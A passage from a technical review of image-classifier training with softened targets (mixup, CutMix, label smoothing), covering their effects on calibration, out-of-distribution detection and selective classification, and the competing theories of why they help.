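Accuracy and detection both improved on all three datasets. On the 200-class data, the revised mixup alone reached an AUROC of 87.72%, so most of the gain came from that change. Putting label smoothing back into AugRevise lowered AUROC from 87.88% to 87.17%. Accuracy on the full ImageNet remained about three points below that of the newer TorchVision network, so AugDelete is the better choice when accuracy matters most.

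### Fifty-six networks and 21 detectors

Those experiments used only a few detection scores. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 scores on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet with different training recipes. The unfamiliar pictures ranged from objects closely related to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images. The table shows the average result over all 21 scores and all datasets for seven of the networks, taken from the paper's supplement.

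| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original recipe | 76.19% | 3.62% | 89.07% | 42.05% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 1.88% | 89.72% | 40.78% |
| RegMixup | 76.69% | 2.94% | 88.14% | 45.87% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 20.40% | 84.13% | 52.89% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 18.79% | 79.65% | 58.89% |
| timm A2 | 79.86% | 8.77% | 86.74% | 55.11% |
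| TorchVision V2 | 80.92% | 41.27% | 74.33% | 62.90% |

In the ImageNet comparison, CutMix lowered average AUROC by 9.4 points, almost twice as much as mixup. The TorchVision recipe, which combines mixup, CutMix and label smoothing with other changes, had the worst detection in the table. By contrast, Chun and colleagues found that CutMix reduced detection error on CIFAR-100. The two studies differ in data, network and detection scores, so whether CutMix helps may depend on the setting. The ImageNet comparison also has only one network per recipe, and the recipes differ in details such as the length of training.

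Training can raise accuracy without making a network worse at detecting unfamiliar classes. AugMix, which keeps hard labels, was about as accurate as mixup and slightly better at detection than the original recipe. Across all 56 networks, detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, mostly because adversarially trained networks had both low accuracy and poor detection. Above that level, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, but the rank correlation was only −0.08, so accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how well a network will detect unfamiliar classes.

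Krumpl and colleagues also found that features were increasingly compressed across four of these networks, in the order original recipe, mixup, CutMix and TorchVision V2. The last three recipes narrowed the distribution of the maximum logit, yet familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlapped more. So the spread of scores shrank in practice, as in the last row of the hypothetical table, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gap.

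The choice of detector can matter as much as the choice of recipe. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. ReAct and SCALE, which clip or rescale a network's features, work very well on the original recipe but lose much of their advantage on others. GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations in many layers, lost only 1.7 points on average. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors like GRAM, or ones based on distances between features, for networks trained with strong regularisation.

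However, a good detector of unfamiliar classes may be useless for finding errors. Across the 56 networks, GRAM, which measures how unusual a picture is, separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of about 90%. On familiar pictures, it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 50.03%, no better than chance, while softmax confidence reached 84.75%.

### Label smoothing makes errors harder to reject

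Coverage is the share of inputs that a selective classifier accepts, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. If it accepts 600 of 1,000 pictures and gets six of them wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 1%. Raising the threshold for acceptance lowers coverage and should also lower risk.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, varying only the smoothing strength for each. They also trained a network to classify every pixel in the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset. They left out mixup and CutMix, which also change the labels. They used the largest softmax probability as the confidence score.

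Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks had to classify every input. As the networks were allowed to reject more uncertain predictions, those trained with smoothing soon had a higher error rate on the remaining inputs than those trained with hard labels, and stronger smoothing did more harm. To keep the error rate on accepted ImageNet images down to 1%, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every image. In one street scene, both kinds of network labelled part of the pavement as road, but only the smoothed network was extremely confident in the error.

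The harm was greater when the data shifted. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, then had each network accept the 9,088 pictures (10%) it was most confident about.

| Smoothing strength | Sketches accepted | Error on accepted photographs | Error on accepted sketches | Errors in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (hard labels) | 1,148 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 168 |
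| 0.1 | 1,666 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 470 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 774 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 905 |

Label smoothing improved overall accuracy on the combined set, but at the usual strength of 0.1 it nearly tripled the errors among the most confident answers. Most of the extra errors were on sketches. A smoothed network can be less confident on average and still rank its mistakes on unusual pictures too high by confidence.

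This may explain why earlier surveys of published networks found that some of the most accurate classifiers were surprisingly bad at rejecting their own errors. Xia and colleagues found that many of these classifiers had been trained with label smoothing. The method is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes do not mention it.

### How smoothing changes the ranking

In theory, label smoothing should preserve the ranking, because the best smoothed output for a class with true probability $\pi_k$ is $(1-\varepsilon)\pi_k + \varepsilon/K$, which increases with $\pi_k$. But a real network fits some pictures better than others, and Xia and colleagues argue that smoothing affects the well-fitted and badly fitted ones differently.

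Their argument compares the slopes of the two losses. Averaged over the true labels, the slope with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - \pi_k$ with hard labels and $p_k - (1-\varepsilon)\pi_k - \varepsilon/K$ with smoothing. For the class the network predicts, $\pi_k$ is the chance that the answer is right, or $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. The extra slope from smoothing is therefore

$$\varepsilon\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

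Label smoothing pushes the top logit down harder when the answer is more likely to be right. Suppose there are ten classes, ε = 0.1, and a network gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on each of two pictures. One answer has a 95% chance of being right and the other a 50% chance.

| Slope for the predicted class | 95% chance of being right | 50% chance of being right | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
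| Hard labels | −0.050 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| Label smoothing | 0.035 | 0.440 | 0.405 |
| Extra slope from smoothing | 0.085 | 0.040 | −0.045 |

Gradient descent lowers a logit when its slope is positive, so both losses push the doubtful answer below the reliable one. Smoothing does this 10% less strongly. This explains why smoothing is harmful but not how harmful it is, since a 10% difference at each step does not obviously lead to three times as many accepted errors. MaxSup addresses the same imbalance by penalising the highest logit, whether or not it is correct.

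Measurements on held-out images support the explanation. Xia and colleagues found that, among predictions with the same softmax confidence, networks trained with label smoothing gave a higher top logit when the prediction was wrong. With hard labels, the top logit was roughly similar for right and wrong predictions. The top logit of a smoothed network therefore provides information about errors that softmax confidence does not.

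### Recovering the ranking with logit normalisation

Logit normalisation, a method proposed by Cattelan and Silva, uses this information. It needs no further training and leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. For each picture, it subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from every logit, then divides the largest result by the overall size of the list:

$$S = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k - \bar z)}{\left(\sum_{k} |z_k - \bar z|^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}}$$

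The exponent $p$ is chosen by trying several values on held-out pictures. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes produces three largest logits of 12, 10 and 9 for one picture and 14, 12 and 11 for another, with all other logits zero. The softmax confidence is 0.84 for both, because the gaps between the three largest logits are the same. With $p = 2$, the normalised score is 0.665 for the first picture and 0.651 for the second. The second picture now ranks lower, and its higher largest logit makes it more likely to be an error in a smoothed network.

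Xia and colleagues prove that adding the same positive amount to every logit lowers the normalised score if the logits are positive and not all equal. The proof does not fully cover the method as they use it, because the method subtracts the average logit, which would cancel a shift shared by all the logits. The subtraction barely changes a shift in only the few largest logits, as in the example. They report that the larger positive logits dominate the score in practice.

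On ImageNet and Cityscapes, normalisation removed most of the harm from label smoothing, so a smoothed network could reject errors well and keep its better overall accuracy. It made little difference to networks trained with hard labels, where the top logit adds almost no information. The success of such a simple correction suggests that a smoothed network retains the information needed to find errors, even though the usual confidence score does not reflect it.

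There is less evidence about mixup. Xia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which mixup also made errors harder to reject, and they leave a closer study to future work.

### What ensembles add

Another approach measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which network is right. A single network trained with label smoothing gives only one set of probabilities, so there is no disagreement between networks to measure. Hofman and colleagues benchmarked many uncertainty methods using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaging over three runs.

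For selective classification, Hofman and colleagues measured accuracy on the accepted pictures across all rejection rates. A single ordinary network was highly competitive. Some of the methods that beat it represent uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible predictions, and others as a set of possible predictions. Hofman and colleagues think the choice of representation matters less than how the underlying ensemble is built.

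An ensemble of separately trained networks had a clearer advantage over a single ordinary network in detecting unfamiliar classes when tested on pictures of textures and of wild plants and animals. Evidential methods, which train one network to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty, were among the worst at detection and did worse than the ordinary network at selective classification.

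## Whether the added uncertainty causes the gains

The usual case for softened targets is a short causal argument:

1. Hard labels make networks overconfident.
2. Overconfidence harms a network's behaviour on new data.
3. Soft targets reduce overconfidence.
4. Therefore, soft targets make networks more robust.

Each premise is true in some form, but the conclusion is broader than the premises allow.

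### Testing the premises

Hard labels cause overconfidence when a network can fit every training label individually. A step in a proof by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, shows how little the form of the label matters. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so a blend with the target 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog has the same average loss as a blend labelled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. It follows that one can pick a picture, keep its hard label, and only then draw its share of the blend:

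$$R_{\text{mix}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\,\alpha)}\big[\ell\big(f(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j),\, y_i\big)\big]$$

The mixup loss is exactly equivalent to training with hard labels only, where each blend gets the label of one of its two pictures. When α = 1, the picture that supplies the label makes up two-thirds of the blend on average. The network still learns to be unsure, because the same blend appears under both labels. Conflicting hard labels therefore prevent overconfidence as effectively as soft labels do.

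Ordinary training sets have one label per picture, so the labels never conflict unless someone softens them. This is a fair defense of softening, and the ablation by Thulasidasan and colleagues supports it. When they blended pictures but kept hard labels, they lost mixup's calibration benefit.

Overconfidence on new data harms calibration by definition. It does not in itself reduce accuracy, since temperature scaling changes a network's confidence without changing its answers. The best argument that overconfidence does reduce accuracy is that it interferes with training. Once a network fits a picture with near certainty, that picture contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the network may stop learning from it before finding the useful features. Some of the theories below make this argument precise, but in them the harm comes from fitting pictures too early in the wrong way, which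 Cutout can partly prevent even with hard labels.

Soft targets do reduce confidence on the training pictures. Carratino and colleagues prove a lower bound for linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy. If $H_{\text{hard}}$ is the average entropy of the predictions after training on hard labels, and the classes are equally common, then after label smoothing the average entropy is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,H_{\text{hard}} + \varepsilon \log K$$

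With ten classes and ε = 0.1, this is at least 0.23 even if $H_{\text{hard}}$ is zero. The bound covers only the training pictures. Xia and colleagues found that on new pictures, smoothing can leave mistakes ranked too high by confidence even though average confidence falls. Defenders can point out that mixup ties the softening to visible signs of a second class, and that RegMixup kept a useful contrast between real pictures and blends.

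If all three premises hold, the network will be better calibrated on data where it would otherwise have been overconfident. The premises don't imply that it will be more accurate in fog, rely less on backgrounds or rank unfamiliar pictures better. Methods with hard labels, such as AugMix and same-label mixing, have improved some of these abilities. Soft labels may still contribute, but mixing might also help in other ways.

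### Mixup as a penalty on steep slopes

Two groups independently showed that the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus penalties on the network's derivatives. The version by Zhang, Deng and colleagues is simpler. Take two classes, with $y = 1$ for cat and $y = 0$ for dog. Let $f(x)$ be the logit for cat and $p$ the resulting probability. In the hard-label form above, a blend lies a fraction 1 − λ of the way from the labelled picture to its partner:

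$$\tilde{x} = x_i + (1-\lambda)(x_j - x_i)$$

If the step is short, a second-order Taylor expansion around $x_i$ approximates the loss. Averaging over partners and weights gives $R_{\text{mix}} \approx \hat{R} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (S_i + Q_i + C_i)$, where $\hat{R}$ is the ordinary loss and

$$S_i = a_1\,(p_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar{x} - x_i)$$

$$Q_i = \tfrac{a_2}{2}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbb{E}_j\big[(\nabla f(x_i)^\top(x_j - x_i))^2\big]$$

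$$C_i = \tfrac{a_2}{2}\,(p_i - y_i)\,\mathbb{E}_j\big[(x_j - x_i)^\top \nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(x_j - x_i)\big]$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average training picture, $a_1$ is the average of 1 − λ, and $a_2$ is the average of (1 − λ)². When α = 1, $a_1$ is 1/3 and $a_2$ is 1/6. When α = 0.2, $a_1$ is about 0.14 and $a_2$ is about 0.07.

- **Slope, $S_i$.** For a cat picture, this grows when the cat logit climbs steeply from the average picture to this one. It counts most for pictures the network fits badly.
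- **Squared slope, $Q_i$.** This penalises large changes in the logit, up or down, in the directions of other training pictures. It counts most when the network is undecided.
- **Curvature, $C_i$.** This depends on how the slope itself changes, and it can be positive or negative. It vanishes almost everywhere for ReLU networks, which are built from flat pieces.

The expansion needs a function with two derivatives and short steps, yet at α = 1 the average step covers a third of the distance to another picture. A toy case shows what can go wrong. Suppose every cat is the number +1, every dog is −1, the two are equally common, and $f(x) = wx$. With α = 1, the losses are:

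| Slope $w$ | Ordinary loss | Approximate mixup loss | Exact mixup loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.436 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.276 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.089 | 0.276 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.385 |

The approximation is very accurate at $w = 1$ but no longer usable at $w = 8$. The exact loss starts to rise again once the slope $w$ passes about 3.5, which keeps the network from becoming overconfident. The approximate loss keeps falling because the factors $p_i - y_i$ and $p_i(1-p_i)$ shrink faster than the slope grows. So in this case the penalties alone cannot stop the logits from growing.

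Carratino and colleagues' version handles this better. They first rewrite the mixup loss exactly, as training on shrunken pictures and smoothed labels with random noise added to both, and then expand it around the shrunken examples. Because the labels there are already soft, the network's predictions stay uncertain enough for the slope penalty to keep working. Carratino and colleagues suggest that this explains why mixing pictures without mixing labels does poorly. Their explanation is probably the best argument that soft targets help accuracy, although here they help by keeping the slope penalty active.

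In their account, soft labels also affect where the penalty pulls the network's slope. The noise in the image is correlated with the noise in the label because both come from the same partner example, so the penalty pulls the slope towards that of a linear model fitted to the data. Without the correlation, it would pull the slope towards zero, as dropout does.

Experiments give the approximation some support. A LeNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss closely followed one trained with real mixup, on both training and test images, although Carratino and colleagues had to drop the curvature term because it made training unstable. They also found lower penalty values in networks trained with mixup than in those trained normally or on the shrunken examples without noise. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested their version of the approximation on two crescents of points, using logistic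 regression and a two-layer network, and found that it stayed close to the true loss.

They also use the expansion to explain resistance to adversarial attacks. For logistic regression and ReLU networks that fit their training data, they prove that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under a small attack, so a low mixup loss guarantees a low loss under that attack. The size of the attack depends on how closely each picture aligns with the network's gradient at that picture, measured by the cosine between them. In a small network trained on 100 random points, the smallest cosine was 0.061, which at α = 1 would guarantee protection only against changes of about 2% of the length of the shortest example. Fog and blur change a picture far more than that. They expect the benefit to be against single-step attacks, which is consistent with mixup's failure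 under stronger ones.

### Learning rare features

A network can get a training picture right by recognising something that belongs to the class or by memorising irrelevant detail in that particular picture. In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) study how augmentation shifts the balance between the two. Their pictures are synthetic, with two classes, and each consists of several patches:

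- One patch holds a feature of the class, such as a cat's face or tail. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare.
- One patch holds strong noise, plus a faint copy of a common feature from a randomly chosen class.
- The remaining patches hold weak background noise.

The network has two layers and one trainable unit per class. Early in training, how fast it learns a feature depends on how many pictures contain that feature, and how fast it memorises noise depends on the noise's strength. Oh and Yun choose the frequencies and strengths so that the network picks up common features first, then strong noise, rare features, background noise and extremely rare features.

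With ordinary training, the network learns the common features and then fits the remaining pictures by memorising their strong noise. The gradients from those pictures then shrink, so the network never learns the rarer features, and its predictions for new pictures that contain them are guesses. Cutout sometimes hides the strong noise and leaves the feature visible, so the network learns rare features too. But Cutout can't hide all the background noise, so the network still doesn't learn extremely rare features. With CutMix, the network learns the common, rare and extremely rare features.

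The next table applies these results to the frequencies in the paper's simulation, where 80% of pictures have a common feature, 15% a rare one and 5% an extremely rare one.

| Training | Features learned | Implied test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Common | 90% |
| Cutout | Common and rare | 97.5% |
| CutMix | All | Almost 100% |

The simulation used 300 examples of three patches each. This setup does not meet all the theorem's assumptions, but each method learned the features the theory predicts.

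CutMix succeeds in this model because of its area rule. The label depends on how many patches come from each picture, not on which ones, so the network has to find some evidence in every patch. This lets it learn rare features, but the same rule produces ghost labels in photographs. Oh and Yun prove that, at the lowest possible loss, all patches from training pictures of the same class contribute equally to the output. This includes the noise patches, and Oh and Yun warn that learning from noise could hurt real networks. Real networks could also learn from the background.

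A similar theory explains mixup's gains by a different mechanism. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) study data in which each class has one common and one rare feature. Ordinary training gives a test error of roughly half the share of pictures with a rare feature, and mixup brings it close to zero. Some blends put a common and a rare feature of the same class in the same patch, so when the network learns to respond to the common one, it also responds a little more to the rare one. This increase is enough for the rare feature to outweigh the misleading traces of common features in new pictures.

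In this account, mixup helps mostly early in training. Zou and colleagues therefore switched it off partway through and finished with ordinary training. The test error was as low as with mixup throughout, or lower. This is some evidence against the uncertainty explanation, because the network kept its gain in accuracy even though training on hard labels rewards high confidence. However, the result covers only in-distribution test images, and calibration may well have worsened.

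### Label smoothing as compression

Label smoothing leaves the pictures alone, so any benefit must come from the targets. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, argues that it makes the network discard details of the picture that are irrelevant to the label. An information bottleneck is a summary $T$ of an input $X$ that keeps as much information as possible about the label $Y$, subject to a limit on its information about $X$:

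$$\text{maximise } I(T;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;T) \le r$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In Kudo's analysis, $T$ is a class drawn at random from the network's output probabilities. He assumes that identical training pictures always have the same label and that the network can produce any output for any training picture. Under these assumptions, he proves that label smoothing always gives an optimal summary and that changing ε covers every useful level of compression.

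The theorem does not fully support this interpretation, because Kudo also proves that hard labels already give an optimal summary, which contains all the information about the label and nothing else. On the training data, the output therefore has no irrelevant detail for smoothing to remove. For ten equally common classes, the summary contains 3.32 bits. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces this to 2.60 bits, and the 0.72 bits it removes are information about the label.

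The claim about irrelevant details therefore rests on experiments on the network's internal features. In one, Kudo trained a ResNet-56 to classify CIFAR-10 pictures that were each partly covered by a handwritten digit, then trained a second classifier to read the digit from the ResNet's last layer of features. The second classifier did much worse when the ResNet had been trained with label smoothing, so smoothing had removed information about the digit. Smoothing did not significantly improve the ResNet's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 labels.

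The other experiment surrounded a handwritten digit with 12 fragments of the same digit. The fragments carry information about the label but add nothing to what the whole digit shows. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the answer showed that the hard-label network used the fragments, while the smoothed network used only the whole digit. Accuracy was 97.99% for the hard-label network and 98.05% for the smoothed one. Kudo hopes that smoothed networks will depend less on backgrounds, but both experiments used test pictures with the same kinds of distraction as the training pictures, and he did not test the networks on pictures where a cue had changed. He acknowledges that a network could compress its output and keep redundant details in its inner layers, so the theorem doesn't explain these results.

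A theory that does cover changed cues suggests the opposite. *For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves that label smoothing and mixup make linear two-class classifiers prefer whichever feature varies least within a class. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the best logit for every cat picture is 2.94. If a background feature has the value 1 in every cat picture, a weight of 2.94 on it always gives that logit. If the value for the cat's own shape ranges from 1 to 3, no single weight on it does. Hard labels don't create this preference, because a larger correct logit always lowers the loss. If the variable feature separates the classes better, training with hard labels and weight decay puts at least half of the squared weight on it.

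One set of experiments tested whether the added uncertainty causes the gains by planting cues in the training data. In a task with aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, one colour value of the corner pixel was set according to the label in the training pictures, while the test pictures were left unchanged. Logistic regression had a high test error at every strength of label smoothing and mixup tried, and a much lower one with hard labels and weight decay. The pattern was the same for a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits with faint background colours that were swapped between classes in the test. These are small models, and the cues always matched the labels in training. Weight decay may also explain much of the difference, since it was used with the hard labels.

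The two accounts of label smoothing may be compatible. Smoothing reduced the influence of Kudo's digits and fragments, which varied from picture to picture, but favoured the planted cues, which were constant within each class. If smoothing favours whatever is most stable within a class, it will help when the most stable feature is the object and hurt when it is the background.

### Softening, mixing and more accurate labels

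These explanations predict different results when one part of a method changes. The papers state few of the predictions below explicitly, so most are inferences from the theories.

| Explanation | Soften labels without mixing | Mix pictures, keep hard labels | Make soft labels more accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added uncertainty | Most of the gain | No gain | Little change if the labels stay equally soft |
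| Slope penalties (mixup) | Little gain | Some gain, fading as confidence grows | No clear prediction |
| Even learning of patches (CutMix) | No gain | Some gain, as with Cutout | Possibly a loss, since labels would no longer reward every patch |
| Compression (label smoothing) | Less irrelevant detail | No effect | Better compression when labels are ambiguous |

Two studies tested softening labels and mixing inputs separately. In the CIFAR-10 ablation by Zhang and colleagues, softening the labels alone gave about a sixth of mixup's gain, and mixing the inputs alone gave almost none. *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations* (2024) classifies pictures of clothing stored as the weights of small networks, so it mixes inputs by averaging those weights instead of pixels. The table gives its accuracy.

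| What training changes | One network per picture | Ten networks per picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 68.30% | 76.01% |
| Labels only, by smoothing | 69.15% | 76.95% |
| Inputs only, by mixing | 72.38% | 77.92% |
| Inputs and labels (mixup) | 74.36% | 78.58% |

Softening alone gave about a seventh of mixup's gain in the first column and just over a third in the second, so added uncertainty is not the main cause of the better accuracy in either study. Mixing alone gave at least two-thirds of the gain on clothing, far more than on CIFAR-10. The slope penalties could explain some of the gain from mixing alone, but they don't explain why that gain depends so much on the data.

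Zhang and colleagues combined blended pictures with smoothed labels and recovered only a fifth of the gain. These labels were also soft but did not indicate the second picture's class, so the rest of the gain seems to come from information about what is in the blend.

The label weights don't have to match the image weights closely. Zou and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with separate weights for the images and the labels, each between 0.5 and 1. Accuracy was as good as with matching weights, or better, even when they drew the two weights independently. Always mixing the images 70:30 and the labels 80:20 also worked. Similarly, CutMix kept about two-thirds of its gain when the labels were split evenly, regardless of the area each image covered.

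This result weakens the idea that mixup works by making the network's output change linearly between examples. It is less of a problem for Carratino and colleagues' explanation, because the image and label are still mixed with those of the same partner example even when the two weights are independent. For weights spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, their formulas imply that three-quarters of the correlation due to the partner remains.

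Nauen and colleagues showed with an object-aware version of CutMix that more accurate labels helped. A theory in which CutMix works by rewarding every patch equally does not predict this improvement, which is also hard to explain by the amount of uncertainty alone. The improvement does fit Oh and Yun's warning about learning from noise.

All of these ablations used test data similar to the training data. Siedel and colleagues ran the closest equivalent on corrupted pictures. They did not mix classes, and they found that softening the labels of noisy pictures added almost nothing.

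### Which theories cover shifted data

| Explanation | Proved for | Tested on | Kind of shift covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope penalties | Short steps between examples | Small networks, LeNet on CIFAR-10 | Small adversarial attacks |
| Rare features (mixup and CutMix) | Two-layer networks on synthetic patches | Synthetic data, CIFAR-10 | None |
| Compression | Outputs of a fully flexible network on its training data | ResNets and a small transformer | None |
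| Preference for stable features | Linear two-class classifiers | Logistic regression, a two-layer network | A cue that changes after training |

The rare-feature theories almost apply to a distribution shift. If pictures with rare features became more common after training, a network that had learned those features would keep its accuracy, while one that only guesses on such pictures would become less accurate. But the theorems assume that test pictures come from the training distribution, and they don't cover fog or unfamiliar classes.

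Results for simplified models can also stop holding when the model changes slightly. Mixup leaves a linear classifier trained with squared error unchanged, but Hanselle and colleagues show that it has an effect if the loss is logistic or the model uses the square of its input. In their experiments on images and on models of human preferences, the best method varied with the task, the measure and the validation data.

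Carratino and colleagues say that their analysis of mixup holds only for in-distribution data, but they also tested the correction they derive from it on shifted data. The correction shrinks each test picture, as mixup does in training, and then stretches the network's outputs back. For a ResNet-50 trained with α = 0.5, it changed the results as follows:

| Test pictures | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
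| ImageNet | 77.7% → 77.8% | 7.1% → 2.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 65.8% → 65.9% | 4.2% → 7.2% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 47.6% → 47.2% | 7.9% → 11.0% |

The correction improved calibration on familiar pictures but worsened it on both shifted sets. On corrupted CIFAR pictures, the disadvantage grew with the severity of the corruption. The correction stretches the network's outputs, which raises its confidence. This helps on familiar data, where mixup has made the network underconfident, but on corrupted pictures the lower confidence gave better calibration.
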